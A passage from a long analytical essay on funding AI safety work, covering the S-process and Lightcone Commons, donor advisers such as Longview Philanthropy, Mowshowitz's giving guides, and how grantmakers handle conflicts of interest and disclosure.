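Foundation staff can make a grant at any time, keep it private, and attach conditions to it. They can also promise a group that they will favour a renewal. An S-process evaluator can do little of this, because she may have no budget next year and the applicant does not know how much influence she has. At a foundation, one person can also follow an organisation for years. Zach wrote that SFF had no institutional knowledge. A commenter corrected him, saying that three to six of the six to 12 evaluators usually return, and that SFC's paid staff and the Speculators stay from round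 to round. That weakens Zach's point, but nobody is responsible for tracking how a particular grantee is doing.

Another commenter said that foundations can decide a project should exist and look for someone to run it, which a person who evaluates for three months and then returns to another job can't easily do. Someone who had tried active grantmaking in reproductive genetics said that each grant took at least days, and more often weeks or months, which is a lot of time to spend without a reasonably firm budget. Speculation grants partly solve this problem, but a biology project may need hundreds of thousands of dollars.

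Zach still worried that evaluators compete for the funder's approval, and so might spend their effort on looking persuasive and recommend what the funder will enjoy reading about. He therefore didn't see why Habryka expected the method to protect funders from grifters.

Habryka answered that the protection comes from criticism. At a foundation, everyone shares one reputation, so the staff present a united front to the donor, which Habryka calls a "mutual reputation protection alliance". Rival evaluators with different worldviews have no such reason to keep quiet about one another's mistakes. He also argued that staff at large institutions waste a lot of effort on internal requirements too.

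I think this is the best argument for the S-process, but I have two reservations. Evaluators in a field this small have to work with each other afterwards, and public dissent has been rare, with only two marked recommendations in 2025, though evaluators may well be franker in private notes and meetings. Criticism also protects funders only if they read it. Habryka suggests that a new funder spend ten hours, which would leave time for that, but the two or three hours he suggests for someone who arrives with a trusted evaluator would not.

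Zach didn't claim to know which model was better. Much of his list describes what a very good foundation could do, and he accepted that real ones tend to become cautious and settle on a single viewpoint. The two models can also be combined, with a foundation taking part in an S-process as one of the evaluators, as the Long-Term Future Fund's managers did on Lightcone Commons.

### What Lightcone Commons changes

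Habryka kept SFF's basic method and removed many of its rules:

| | SFF main round, 2026 | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | Once a year | Every three months |
| Deadline to decision | About five months | About two months in the first round |
| What evaluators must cover | Skim about 200 applications, assess 50 | Whatever they choose |
| Meetings between evaluators | Required | Optional |
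| Speculation grant needed first | Almost always | No |
| Matching pledges | A boost in the calculation | Ordinary evidence |
| Individuals | Need a fiscal sponsor before applying | Can apply without one |

Letting evaluators ignore most applications addresses the complaint about hours. Someone who knows AI policy can rank policy groups and leave the technical work to others. But an unusual application may fall outside everyone's speciality. At SFF, by Habryka's account, at least one evaluator investigated every application. On his platform, staff read all applications as they arrive and give each an initial rating of one to five stars. A commenter asked how much those ratings would influence funding. Evaluators aren't bound by them, but with thousands of applications expected, few evaluators will open many that start with one star.

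The application has four required sections, covering the work, the use of the money, the people and the practical details. Applicants can edit it after submitting. Lightcone Commons also imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, and evaluators may recommend groups that never applied anywhere.

A commenter calculated from the announced dates that applicants could still wait two to five months. Habryka replied that only the first round needed a fixed deadline and that later waits should average around two months. He hopes to move to monthly rounds, probably in early 2027, which he thinks would cut the average wait to two or three weeks. Lightspeed had also promised to be fast. Habryka did not explain in his reply how evaluators who need 20 to 30 hours for each quarterly update would manage one every month.

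A funder who wants faster decisions can give someone a budget for "direct grants", the platform's version of speculation grants. Suppose a grantor with $50,000 makes five grants of $10,000. If the next round allocates at least $10,000 to three of those projects, the first $10,000 for each goes back to the grantor, who can then grant that $30,000 again. The $20,000 spent on the other two is not replaced unless a funder chooses to refill the budget. Grantors who anticipate the evaluators' choices can therefore keep making grants almost indefinitely, while those with unusual taste run out of money. Funders can correct for this by topping up the budgets of people whose unusual grants later turn out well.

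If the first round moved $20 million at the full fees, evaluators would share up to $400,000 (2%) and the platform would collect $600,000 (3%), whereas Lightspeed's five evaluators shared $100,000. Better pay should attract people who would never volunteer for 50 hours of reading, but it also gives each evaluator a financial reason to win over funders.

The funders on the first round's provisional list planned to give at least $24 million in total. Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that others put in the same amount, Dustin Moskovitz planned about $5 million, and two anonymous donors planned at least $5 million between them. The Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund planned about $2 million each. The smallest named funder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, planned about $100,000. Under the bill-splitting rule, Tallinn would pay about $41,000 and Stuhlmüller about $400 towards a $100,000 project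 that every funder wanted. A small funder therefore pays very little towards popular projects, and her money will mostly make a difference to projects that few others want.

Funders could withdraw until the end, so their plans were only intentions. Once they lock them in, they have two months to pay, and Habryka bars anyone who misses that deadline from future rounds.

Habryka had promised recommendations by about 23 October 2026. By November, Lightcone Commons had settled the first round's grants and published a report on them, so it kept at least roughly to schedule. Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators, then made the platform the focus of his year-end advice to donors. He explains in *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that he hadn't had time to update his usual long guide to nonprofits.

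The platform has also begun to add something like SFF's tracks, which Habryka had deliberately left out. Applicants can now enter through an Epistemics Fund sponsored by the nonprofit Ought, as Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* explains. Their applications also go into the standard round. Habryka had always said that individual funders could call for proposals on their own subjects. Unlike SFF, he doesn't have to guess in advance how much each subject will receive.

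## Donor advisers and published giving guides

Unlike a donor to a pooled fund, a donor who uses an adviser can refuse any grant. The difference is small, though, if she accepts almost everything the adviser recommends, because the adviser is then effectively choosing the grants.

### Telling advice from delegation

Suppose an adviser recommends 20 grants worth $5 million in total, and the donor turns down one worth $2 million. She has followed 95% of the recommendations by number but only 60% by value, and the second figure looks much less like delegation.

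A donor who accepts all of her adviser's recommendations may be deferring to him, or he may have learned what she likes and stopped suggesting anything else. Karnofsky raised the second possibility when he worried that staff recommend what they can easily justify to a donor. She can check by asking whether he has ever recommended something he expected her to dislike.

It also matters who proposed the grants. If the donor brings ten projects she has heard about and the adviser checks them, she may be making all the important choices even if the two never disagree. If the adviser finds all ten, she is choosing from his short list and doesn't know what he left off.

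At Longview Philanthropy, staff find most of the projects on the short list. *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, a 2026 job notice, lists a grantmaker's duties as including seeking out proposals, recruiting founders for new organisations and running calls for proposals. According to *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)*, a 2025 notice, grantmakers also help decide whether to fund a project from Longview's own funds or recommend it to a donor. Longview does not appear to publish the share of its recommendations that donors accept, so a client can calculate only her own acceptance rate.

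### How Longview investigates a grant

Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018 to advise major donors. It now concentrates on AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics. Longview's *Grantmaking* describes an investigation in two stages. Staff and outside experts put together a long list of projects. For the most promising, staff write down what they would need to know before recommending a grant, including how good the key people are, what would happen without the money, and how the project could fail or do harm. They then try to answer those questions, settle the budget and make concrete predictions. Longview recommends the grant if at least two team members consider it exceptional.

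This rule probably puts Longview between a regrantor and a voting committee. If the five independent experts in the regranting example funded only projects that at least two of them supported, they would fund an excellent project 47% of the time and a bad one 8%. Both rates are lower than when one supporter is enough and higher than under a majority vote.

The donor receives a written report with the main evidence, the best case against the grant, predictions with probabilities, and a plan for following the grantee's progress. If she approves, Longview checks the organisation's governance and registration and helps transfer the money. Longview later asks, among other things, whether it would make the same grant again, and it investigates again before any renewal.

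The case against a grant is the most valuable part of a recommendation for a donor who wants to decide for herself, because the adviser usually knows of weaknesses that she doesn't. But the people recommending the grant also write the case against it, and the donor has little way of telling whether they left anything out.

It is unclear how many grants get the full treatment. The 2026 job notice allows for "very brief and rapid investigations and writeups where warranted", and Longview has grown very quickly. It directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. In the first half of 2026 the running total on its website rose from $89 million to $266 million, an increase of $177 million, or almost three times the whole of 2025. (The running total must leave some money out, since Longview had already claimed by mid-2025 to have moved or influenced more than $120 million.)

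Staff numbers grew more slowly, from 24 in late 2025 to about 35 listed in Longview Philanthropy's *About*. Larger grants can explain part of the gap, because a $5 million grant doesn't take ten times as long to investigate as a $500,000 one. A client still has reason to ask how many hours went into her report.

### From recommendations towards funds

Longview has offered donors to AI safety four main routes:

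| Route | Open to | Who decides each grant | What the donor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full advisory service | Donors of over $1M a year | Donor | Teaching, introductions, recommendations and follow-up |
| AI grant recommendations | Donors of over $100,000 a year who already accept the case for AI risk | Donor | An introductory call and a choice of top grants |
| Frontier AI Fund | Donors of over $100,000 | Longview | A private report |
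| Emerging Challenges Fund | Anyone, until September 2026 | Longview | A public annual report |

When Longview opened its service for donors above $100,000 in early 2025, it put access to its grant recommendations first and the Frontier AI Fund second. By the end of the year, it described its private funds as the "primary offering" for these donors. The change makes sense for a small team, since deciding how to spend a fund's money takes less work than persuading several donors to support the same project. But donors who come to Longview for advice may end up delegating their giving decisions.

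The Frontier AI Fund started in December 2024. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, the fund had raised $20 million by September 2025 and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations, an average of about $617,000 each. It can seed new groups, respond to urgent requests and pay for advocacy as well as research. Longview offers a report on these grants only to people considering a gift of more than $100,000.

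Individual recommendations have a clear advantage over a fund because the adviser can consider who the donor is. Some projects need money from a particular country, or would look less independent if they relied on one large foundation. Longview tries to match such projects with donors by location and industry.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, ran the Emerging Challenges Fund for the public. In 2025 the fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, an average of about $690, and made six grants. These paid for AI policy work in the US and Europe, talks between the US and China on AI and arms control, and tests of what AI systems can do, including whether they could help someone misuse biology. Longview highlighted the fund in its appeal to donors that winter, then closed it in 2026. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* explains that running a public fund across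 several causes well takes sustained attention, and that Longview is better placed to advise major donors.

The fund's small size supports that decision. It took in about 2.5% as much as Longview directed in 2025, yet it needed its own donors, reports and grant decisions. However, small donors can no longer give through Longview. Longview referred them to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, which Longview had not evaluated in depth and which had given money to the Emerging Challenges Fund.

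### Who pays for free advice

Longview charges donors nothing, so other philanthropists cover its costs. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, lists ten grants to Longview totaling about $22 million. The largest, just under $16 million, pays for operations, according to Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (October 2024)* (2024). The Effective Altruism Forum page *Longview Philanthropy* also names individual backers, including Justin Rockefeller and Martin and Tom Crowley.

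Longview's advice is free to donors but may still be expensive to provide. If each employee costs $200,000 a year, Longview's 24 people cost $4.8 million in 2025, or 8% of the $60 million it directed. Lightcone Commons, by comparison, charges 5%. With 35 people and $350 million in 2026, Longview's cost would fall to 2%. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that its advice was fairly expensive per dollar directed in 2025 and much cheaper in 2026.

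To protect its independence, Longview refuses donations from frontier AI companies, their founders and board members, and foundations they control. Donors can't direct its evaluations or choose its focus areas. As written, the rule keeps the pledged wealth of Anthropic's founders out of Longview's funds, but it doesn't mention ordinary employees, whose shares are in the same company. It is also unclear whether Longview would advise a founder who then paid grantees directly.

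### Coefficient Giving and Founders Pledge

Coefficient Giving spent most of its history advising one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. It now also wants other donors, which is partly why it changed its name in November 2025. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, more than double the year before and about a fifth of its 2025 total across all causes. The team that works with donors grew from two people to ten.

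Coefficient Giving offers donors who want to fund only AI safety a much larger research operation than Longview does. Its technical safety team alone raised its giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Coefficient Giving also publishes most of its AI-safety grants, so prospective partners can see what kinds of work it funds before speaking to anyone. Alexander Berger's letter is unusually frank for a document that donors will read. He admits that people who expected rapid AI progress had predicted it much better than he had, and that the technical safety team had started slowly.

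Coefficient Giving already provides most of the field's funding, so a donor who follows its advice adds little variety to what gets funded. She may be better off with an adviser who disagrees with Coefficient Giving.

Founders Pledge suits people whose wealth is still tied up in a company. Entrepreneurs pledge to give away a share of what they make when they sell, and Founders Pledge then advises them for free. It covers many causes, including climate change and global health, and publishes long research reports that non-members can read. Its public research is more useful than Longview's to a founder who hasn't chosen a cause. A donor who has already settled on AI safety probably needs a specialist, because broad research on causes won't help her choose between two interpretability groups.

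### Mowshowitz's guides

Published guides offer giving advice to the general public. The most detailed one in AI safety is by Zvi Mowshowitz, who first published it in 2024 after serving as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) combines his findings from two SFF rounds with notes on organisations that didn't apply.

He groups the organisations by the kind of work they do, without ranking them, and gives each a high, medium or low level of confidence. Even a low rating is praise, because most organisations don't make the list. He also estimates whether each group could use less than $250,000, up to about $2 million, or more. For readers who won't do any research, he bolds the groups he thinks are safe choices for a modest gift, provided the reader shares their aims.

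He acknowledges that, although he spent far more time than SFF required, he couldn't investigate every promising application seriously and relied heavily on rules of thumb. He advises readers making a donation that is large for them to do research in proportion to its size, but he tells small donors not to let the search for the best option stop them from giving. He also warns readers not to let him or anyone else decide for them which causes matter, especially in AI policy, where a donor could easily fund lobbying she opposes.

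Mowshowitz's confidence levels don't indicate how closely he had examined each adviser's recommendations. He gave the Effective Institutions Project high confidence as a donor adviser because he liked its other work, although he hadn't reviewed its advice. He gave Longview low confidence even though he had heard its pitch, looked at its portfolio and found good grants there. He worried that Longview would favour well-known, easily explained organisations, and wouldn't have used it as his only source.

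Omissions are even harder to interpret. Mowshowitz leaves out organisations he considers poor choices, organisations that asked not to appear and organisations he never looked at, without saying which are which. A donor therefore can't learn from the guide which organisations an experienced evaluator considers a waste of money, which may be the most useful thing he knows.

Guides also go out of date. There is no 2026 edition, so readers still have to use one that lists the Long-Term Future Fund and mentions the Emerging Challenges Fund, both of which have since closed. Groups that needed money in 2025 may have raised plenty since then. He suggests asking an organisation about its current needs before making a gift that is large relative to those needs.

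### Advising AI-company staff

Many advisers now want clients who work at AI companies. Longview began meeting such donors early, holding a session for employees of a technology company in February 2025. In late 2025 it planned to hire someone to look after wealthy donors interested in AI safety.

Personal advice won't reach most of the roughly 2,650 people in Anthropic's donation programme. If one in ten of them wanted a personal adviser on AI safety, Longview's advisory team of nine would have about 29 new clients each, and several of the nine work on content or internal systems instead of advising. Those without an adviser will have to use funds, platforms, guides or one another.

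Mowshowitz prefers the last of these. He encourages employees of AI labs to compare notes with people they know and trust, so that they needn't all repeat the same research, and he worries about handing too many decisions to large institutions. Comparing notes costs nothing and suits people who already discuss the technology at work. But colleagues may share their company's assumptions about which risks are serious and which policies are reasonable, so the group should include someone from outside.

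He has also offered to act as an individual grantmaker. Anyone could give him a budget through Manifund, and for a substantial amount he would accept general directions, such as a preferred cause. He warned that, because he had very little time, he would rely mostly on what he already knew.

Once people know that a newly rich donor controls a lot of money, they start pitching to her, including her friends and colleagues. Advisers seldom mention that keeping the final decision leaves her exposed to this pressure. Mowshowitz says that Jaan Tallinn set up SFF largely so that he could truthfully tell people the decisions were out of his hands, which a client who can overrule her adviser can't do. For a donor who works among potential grantees, this alone may justify full delegation, even if the delegate chooses no better than an adviser would.

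### Private advice and outside checks

Longview sends reports on its private funds only to donors. It says this lets it support riskier, more ambitious or confidential projects. To report honestly, staff have to say whether a founder is competent, and they will write more bluntly if the founder and her future employers can't read the report. Some policy groups would also lose influence if opponents could see who funded them and why.

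Donors have their own reasons to want privacy. In 2010 Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, wrote a guest post for GiveWell about his giving and called an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". Olson reports that sixteen years later the former White House official Taylor Budowich used the remark to attack Anthropic's views on charity. Effective altruists encourage donors to explain their reasoning in public, as Amodei did, but people at AI companies who saw the attack would probably be more cautious about doing so.

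When a fund doesn't publish a list of its grants, outsiders can't find mistakes in them. When Longview described its Digital Sentience Fund in late 2025, a commenter endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but not this one, because he expected it to support unfocused work on whether today's AIs are conscious. The fund's manager replied that he also aimed for a good long-term future and ranked the commenter's favourite kind of work near the top. The commenter then conceded that he knew of no great opportunities the manager was missing. Without a list of grants, he could only guess what the fund supported and couldn't say which grants he thought were mistakes.

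Secrecy also limits what the adviser learns. Mowshowitz could tell Longview about organisations it hadn't evaluated because he had seen its portfolio, but other people with local knowledge can't do the same. According to Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy*, outside reviewers have examined Longview only as a grantmaker, so their reviews don't cover its advice.

The case for privacy is strong for names and personal judgments, but much weaker for aggregate figures. Longview attaches probabilities to its predictions, so it could publish how often the events it considered 70% likely happened. It could also report how many recommendations donors rejected, and neither figure would expose a grantee or a donor.

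Longview planned to publish a final report on the Emerging Challenges Fund by the end of 2026. After that, people with less than $100,000 to give will have no regular report on Longview's AI grants unless it starts publishing something else.

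## Conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that gives someone choosing grants a reason other than merit to favour one. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* also covers perceived conflicts, because people can lose trust even in a fair decision. When an adviser keeps her list of grants private, outsiders can't see whether money went to her friends, former employer or own projects.

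Suppose a grantmaker gives $50,000 to a research group that employs her husband, and the group achieves nothing. She had a conflict of interest before she decided anything, and would have had it even if the grant had gone well. She may have made an ordinary mistake, or she may overrate that type of research whoever does it. She may also have honestly agreed with the group's approach for years, which could be how she met her husband. Nobody can tell from a single grant whether her marriage influenced the decision, and she may not know herself. Rules therefore cover ties, which people can list, rather than motives. None of the cases below shows that anyone chose a grant for the wrong reason.

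### Choosing among colleagues' projects

In the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the six Main Track evaluators included Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. MIRI also applied and received a recommendation of $1,607,000, of which $46,000 came from the Main Track and $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track, where neither man was an evaluator.

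That is roughly what one would expect if the two left decisions about MIRI to other people. In SFF's late-2021 round, evaluators declared their conflicts at the start and voted on them as a group. Anyone with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but couldn't join the discussion of it or fund it. SFF does not appear to have published its conflict-of-interest rule for 2025, or how much each evaluator gave to whom.

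The totals can't show whether working alongside Bourgon and Soares changed what other evaluators thought of MIRI, or how the two of them ranked groups that compete with MIRI for donations. Outside donors provided a further check, because all but $215,000 of the recommendation was a matching pledge. To collect it in full, MIRI had to raise $1,392,000 elsewhere by the end of 2025.

Some ties are less direct. SFF recommended $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, including $251,000 from the Main Track, and named MIRI as the receiving charity for half of it. A rule about an evaluator's employer should therefore say whether it covers projects that the employer hosts. Outsiders can't check the three evaluators who chose to stay anonymous for ties. Speculators, who make SFF's fast early grants, can also be anonymous.

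Manifund names its regrantors, and some of them voluntarily disclose their ties to grantees. When Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, she wrote that she worked at the AI Futures Project, which had been working with Lightcone on new projects. Thomas Larsen also included a conflict-of-interest note with a $10,000 grant to Lightcone. Donors can read these notes alongside the reasons for each grant.

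Sometimes a grantmaker is involved in the work being funded. In May 2026 Neel Nanda gave $19,000 to a project called "MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning". Nanda supervises researchers in the MATS training programme, and the title suggests this was a project in his own group. A supervisor knows better than almost anyone whether such a project deserves more money, but also gains if it succeeds, since supervisors usually share authorship of the resulting paper.

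### Housing and family ties: the 2017 OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic.

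The relationships disclosed near the end were a reason for caution about the grant, but they were also part of the case for it. Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two best candidates for a partnership, largely because of the views of its technical advisers, who included Amodei and Christiano. It also expected existing informal relationships between its staff and OpenAI's to help them communicate.

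Open Philanthropy consulted other AI labs and safety organisations. The two-sentence disclosure describes who lived with whom but doesn't identify anyone without such ties who checked the decision, which would be more useful to readers.

Five months later, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing these disclosures by default and removed most of the old ones. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says some disclosures had unnecessarily infringed on the privacy of staff and grantees. Open Philanthropy's decision-makers still considered relationships before approving a grant.

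GiveWell, a charity evaluator, continued to publish its ties to other organisations. *Relationship Disclosures* names three staff members who used to work for IDinsight, a grantee. It also records that GiveWell's chief executive sits on the board of managers of Open Philanthropy, an important tie because much of GiveWell's money comes from that funder. Another disclosure is that Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, sits on GiveWell's board and recuses herself from its decisions about two charity leaders who help choose some of Anthropic's directors, and about their organisations.

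### Intermediaries that also need grants

Lightcone Infrastructure runs Lightcone Commons but also depends on grants from some of the platform's funders. SFF's 2025 round recommended a $1,311,000 grant to Lightcone from Jaan Tallinn, who later became the largest named funder in the platform's first round. Lightcone was also the receiving charity for four other projects, with recommended grants totaling $1,197,000.

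Lightcone therefore has a financial reason to keep Tallinn happy. This may not usually matter, because the software splits the cost of the grants by a fixed rule. It could matter when people use discretion. Oliver Habryka personally selects any evaluator not chosen by a funder, and if the funders can't agree on the final grants, he can broker a compromise or remove a funder.

Habryka was also a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) when it decided to send part of its remaining money through his platform. To avoid any appearance of a conflict, Lightcone waived both its own fee and the evaluators' fee on that money. The fund planned to contribute roughly $2 million, so the waiver removed a direct gain of about $100,000. But a new platform still benefits indirectly from having another large funder in its first round.

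### Pay that rises with the money moved

Fees can create a conflict of interest even when nobody knows the applicants. Suppose a funder on Lightcone Commons trusts an evaluator with $3 million, and the evaluator finds good uses for only $2 million. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, so the evaluator would lose $20,000 by recommending that the funder keep the remaining $1 million. The platform would lose another $30,000 in fees.

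In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's late-2021 round, evaluators could assign money to an option called "hold", which returned it to the funders for later rounds. Each evaluator would have held back a substantial part of the total if deciding alone.

An evaluator paid 2% of each grant earns $1,000 from a $50,000 grant whichever group receives it. The fee is therefore less likely to affect which projects she recommends than how much she recommends giving and how hard she works to win funders. A flat fee, like the $20,000 each evaluator received in Lightcone's 2023 round, removes the incentive to recommend giving more. A funder could also remove it by paying the same 2% on any money the evaluator recommends not giving.

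There is a reasonable case for charging. *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a conversation between Habryka and Manifund's Austin Chen, includes the argument that organisations coordinate better when they charge one another a fair price than when they give everything away. Advisers that don't charge may also have an incentive to move more money, because those that raise their running costs from other philanthropists, such as Longview Philanthropy, may find it easier to do so when they can report a larger total.

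### AI-company shareholders paying for scrutiny

Some AI-safety groups test AI companies' models, compare the companies' safety practices or campaign for laws that would restrict them. Those companies' employees and investors are now among the people most able to fund such groups.

A donor who works at Anthropic and holds $10 million in its shares would lose $100,000 if a damaging report lowered the share price by 1%. She might still want the report, since many people at AI companies worry about the technology, and an insider may know which risks outsiders have failed to examine. But she could also come to see the company's gentler critics as more sensible, without intending to protect her shares. Critics might also choose subjects that won't upset a donor they hope to keep.

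Four Manifund regrantors backed the AI-oversight group Transluce in March 2026, including Ethan Perez of Anthropic and Nanda of Google DeepMind. Perez and Nanda used budgets from Manifund's programme, not their employers' money. The other two worked outside AI companies, which is some reassurance that the project didn't appeal only to company staff.

Larger sums come from investors in Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first big investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, also took part. In 2025, SFF recommended that Tallinn give $548,000 to METR, which tests advanced models, and $371,000 to AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices. A watchdog that refused money from Anthropic investors would have to do without two of the field's most important funders.

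Longview's rule against AI-company money only partly addresses conflicts of interest, because it doesn't cover donations from ordinary employees. Those employees could instead give to a watchdog through a pooled fund whose manager owns no AI shares. No single donor could then threaten to withdraw over a particular report, though donors from the same company would still share an interest in its share price. The AI Safety Fund is less independent of AI companies, because they helped pay for it and their industry body now manages it.

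A watchdog can limit how much money it accepts from people with a stake in any one company. It can keep operating without them if they supply 10% of its budget, but probably not if they supply 60%. Donors can reduce their own conflict of interest by selling their shares before they choose grants, but most Anthropic employees can't do that yet.

### What the written rules cover

The intermediaries' rules deal with quite different problems:

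| Intermediary | What the rule covers | Who decides what to do | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund (2020 draft) | Romance, family, shared housing, close friendship, joint projects | Mostly fixed by the rule | Ties behind approved grants, unless the manager stood aside |
| SFF (2021 practice) | Any conflict an evaluator declares | The evaluators, by vote | Names of most evaluators |
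| Manifund | Regrantors' grants to their own projects | Manifund's staff | Regrantor, amount and reasons for every grant |
| Longview Philanthropy | Its own income from frontier AI companies and their leaders | Nobody, since it refuses all such money | The rule itself |
| Coefficient Giving | Family, partners, close friends, past employers, mentors, investments | Legal team, consulting leadership | A summary of the policy |

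*Request for Feedback* (Habryka, 2020) sets out the LTFF's draft conflict-of-interest policy, which is unusually specific. Managers would have to recuse themselves from decisions involving a close relative, a current partner, or a partner from the past year. If a romantic relationship ended earlier, the manager could vote, but the fund would publicly disclose the relationship if it made the grant. The draft suggests counting these older relationships if they involved more than three dates or lasted longer than two weeks.

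The draft policy in *Request for Feedback* required no action for an ordinary friendship between a grantmaker and an applicant. It required disclosure but not recusal for a close friendship, meaning around four hours a month together, and for a joint project with at least $10,000 at stake or more than 50 hours of work. A grantmaker whose husband worked for the applicant could still vote, as long as the fund disclosed the relationship. A separate draft from the fund's host charity barred managers from voting to fund their own organisations, though they could argue against such a grant.

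Several commenters disliked the detail. One thought that a cautious donor who read references to drug use and partners' other partners would learn little and would associate the fund with them. Habryka replied that more than half of the abuses of power he had seen arise from conflicts of interest came from romantic relationships, and that vaguely worded policies had hardly ever addressed them. He accepted a compromise in which a short policy would be published prominently and the detailed version kept elsewhere.

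Coefficient Giving leaves more to judgment. Staff who investigate grants update a list of their relationships and financial interests at least once a year. The legal team reviews the list and may tell the other approvers about a tie, bring in an independent reviewer or remove the investigator from the case. Its decision depends on how strong the tie is and whether anyone else could do the review. Employees can be faulted for failing to disclose a conflict, but never for disclosing too much.

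The policy also discourages staff from serving on grantees' boards and suggests they attend as observers instead. This is a change from 2017, when the main argument for the OpenAI grant was the partnership that came with Karnofsky's board seat. Staff may not trade shares on a restricted list, and must disclose gifts worth more than $50 that they can't politely refuse.

### What a fund loses by excluding people

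In the discussion of *Request for Feedback*, Habryka defended his draft mainly by arguing that usually only one or two of the LTFF's managers knew enough about a project to assess it, and that they were also the most likely to have a conflict of interest. The managers were part-time and couldn't spend more than about an hour together on each grant. If the best-informed manager recused themselves, he expected the others either to reject a good project or to take that manager's word for it. He also argued that strict recusal would punish projects for working closely with grantmakers.

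One commenter replied that the manager could abstain from voting but still supply information, and that the others would then have to investigate more carefully. Another objected that a judge who recuses herself leaves the debate entirely. The rule achieves nothing if a conflicted manager still effectively makes the decision.

Habryka also suggested, as a middle option, giving a conflicted manager's vote less weight. If that manager scores a project +5 and two colleagues score it +1 and +2, the average is 2.7, enough to pass a threshold of 2.5. Counting the conflicted vote at half weight lowers the average to 2.2, and the project fails. But if the manager's enthusiasm has persuaded both colleagues to score it +3, the project passes with an average of 3.4 at half weight and 3.0 with the manager recused, because neither measure limits how far colleagues trust the manager.

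Research on medical grants supports part of Habryka's argument. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Danielle Li (2017) found that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health were better at telling good applications from bad ones in their own area, but also more biased in favour of that area. The gain from their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so choosing more impartial reviewers could have made the decisions worse.

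However, Li's reviewers were close to the applicants' subject, not necessarily to the applicants. Her result is a good reason to let an interpretability researcher judge interpretability grants, but a much weaker reason to let someone judge a housemate's application, and no reason to let them judge a spouse's. Working with an applicant for 50 hours reveals a lot about the quality of their work. A romance may reveal very little about it, while making rejection far more painful. It therefore makes sense for the draft to treat romance and professional collaboration differently, but its permissive rule on a partner's employer is hard to defend.

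The amount of information lost through a recusal also depends on who else can decide. In an S-process with 12 evaluators, one other enthusiast can fund the project, as MIRI's result suggests. A fund where a single manager does nearly all the work on each application has no one to take that manager's place. A regrantor who recuses themselves doesn't make the grant, but can refer the applicant to other regrantors. The argument against recusal was therefore strongest for a small part-time committee in 2020, and is weaker now that more people in the field choose grants.

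Recusal also doesn't stop two managers who each stand aside for their own friends from voting for each other's. Most rules focus on favouritism, although a conflict can also lead someone to reject a good project. Habryka's draft lists old quarrels, political opponents and competing organisations as reasons to consider disclosure. But he didn't plan to write conflict statements for rejected applications, since the fund kept those private, so an applicant turned down by a rival would not find out about the conflict.

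### What happens after disclosure

Donors can only take a conflict into account if they know about it. One commenter on the 2020 draft compared the LTFF to a public company, whose many outside shareholders need published information, and Open Philanthropy to a private company, because its few main donors could ask for details directly. This is a good argument for telling donors about conflicts, but the experimental evidence on whether disclosure improves their decisions is discouraging.

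In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more for accurate estimates suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the other person guessed too high suggested about $20 if they kept this incentive secret and about $24 if they had to disclose it.

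The people receiving the advice discounted it more after the disclosure, but not enough to offset the advisers' greater exaggeration. Their estimates rose from about $17 when the conflict was hidden to about $18 when it was disclosed. The researchers concluded that advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have given a warning, and may also exaggerate to offset the discount they expect.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice harder to refuse. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would imply that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure fell when the disclosure came from someone else, or when people could decide in private. A donor would therefore do better to read about her adviser's ties in a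 written report and decide later than to hear about them from the adviser in person.

These were short experiments, mostly between strangers. A grantmaker who exaggerates may lose her reputation, and rival evaluators can investigate a tie, which someone guessing at a jar of coins can't do. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) also offers some support for disclosure. It found that having to disclose conflicts made advisers more likely to avoid them when they could. This suggests that disclosure works best for ties that people can choose, such as board seats, shares and percentage fees, and less well for friendships that began years before the application.

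Public disclosure also reduces privacy. Commenters on the LTFF's draft worried that people would avoid applying if receiving a grant could make a past relationship public. One suggested letting applicants ask a particular manager to recuse themselves, since recusals stayed private. This would protect applicants' privacy and keep the conflict from affecting the vote, but the fund would lose that manager's judgment.

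### Review by outsiders
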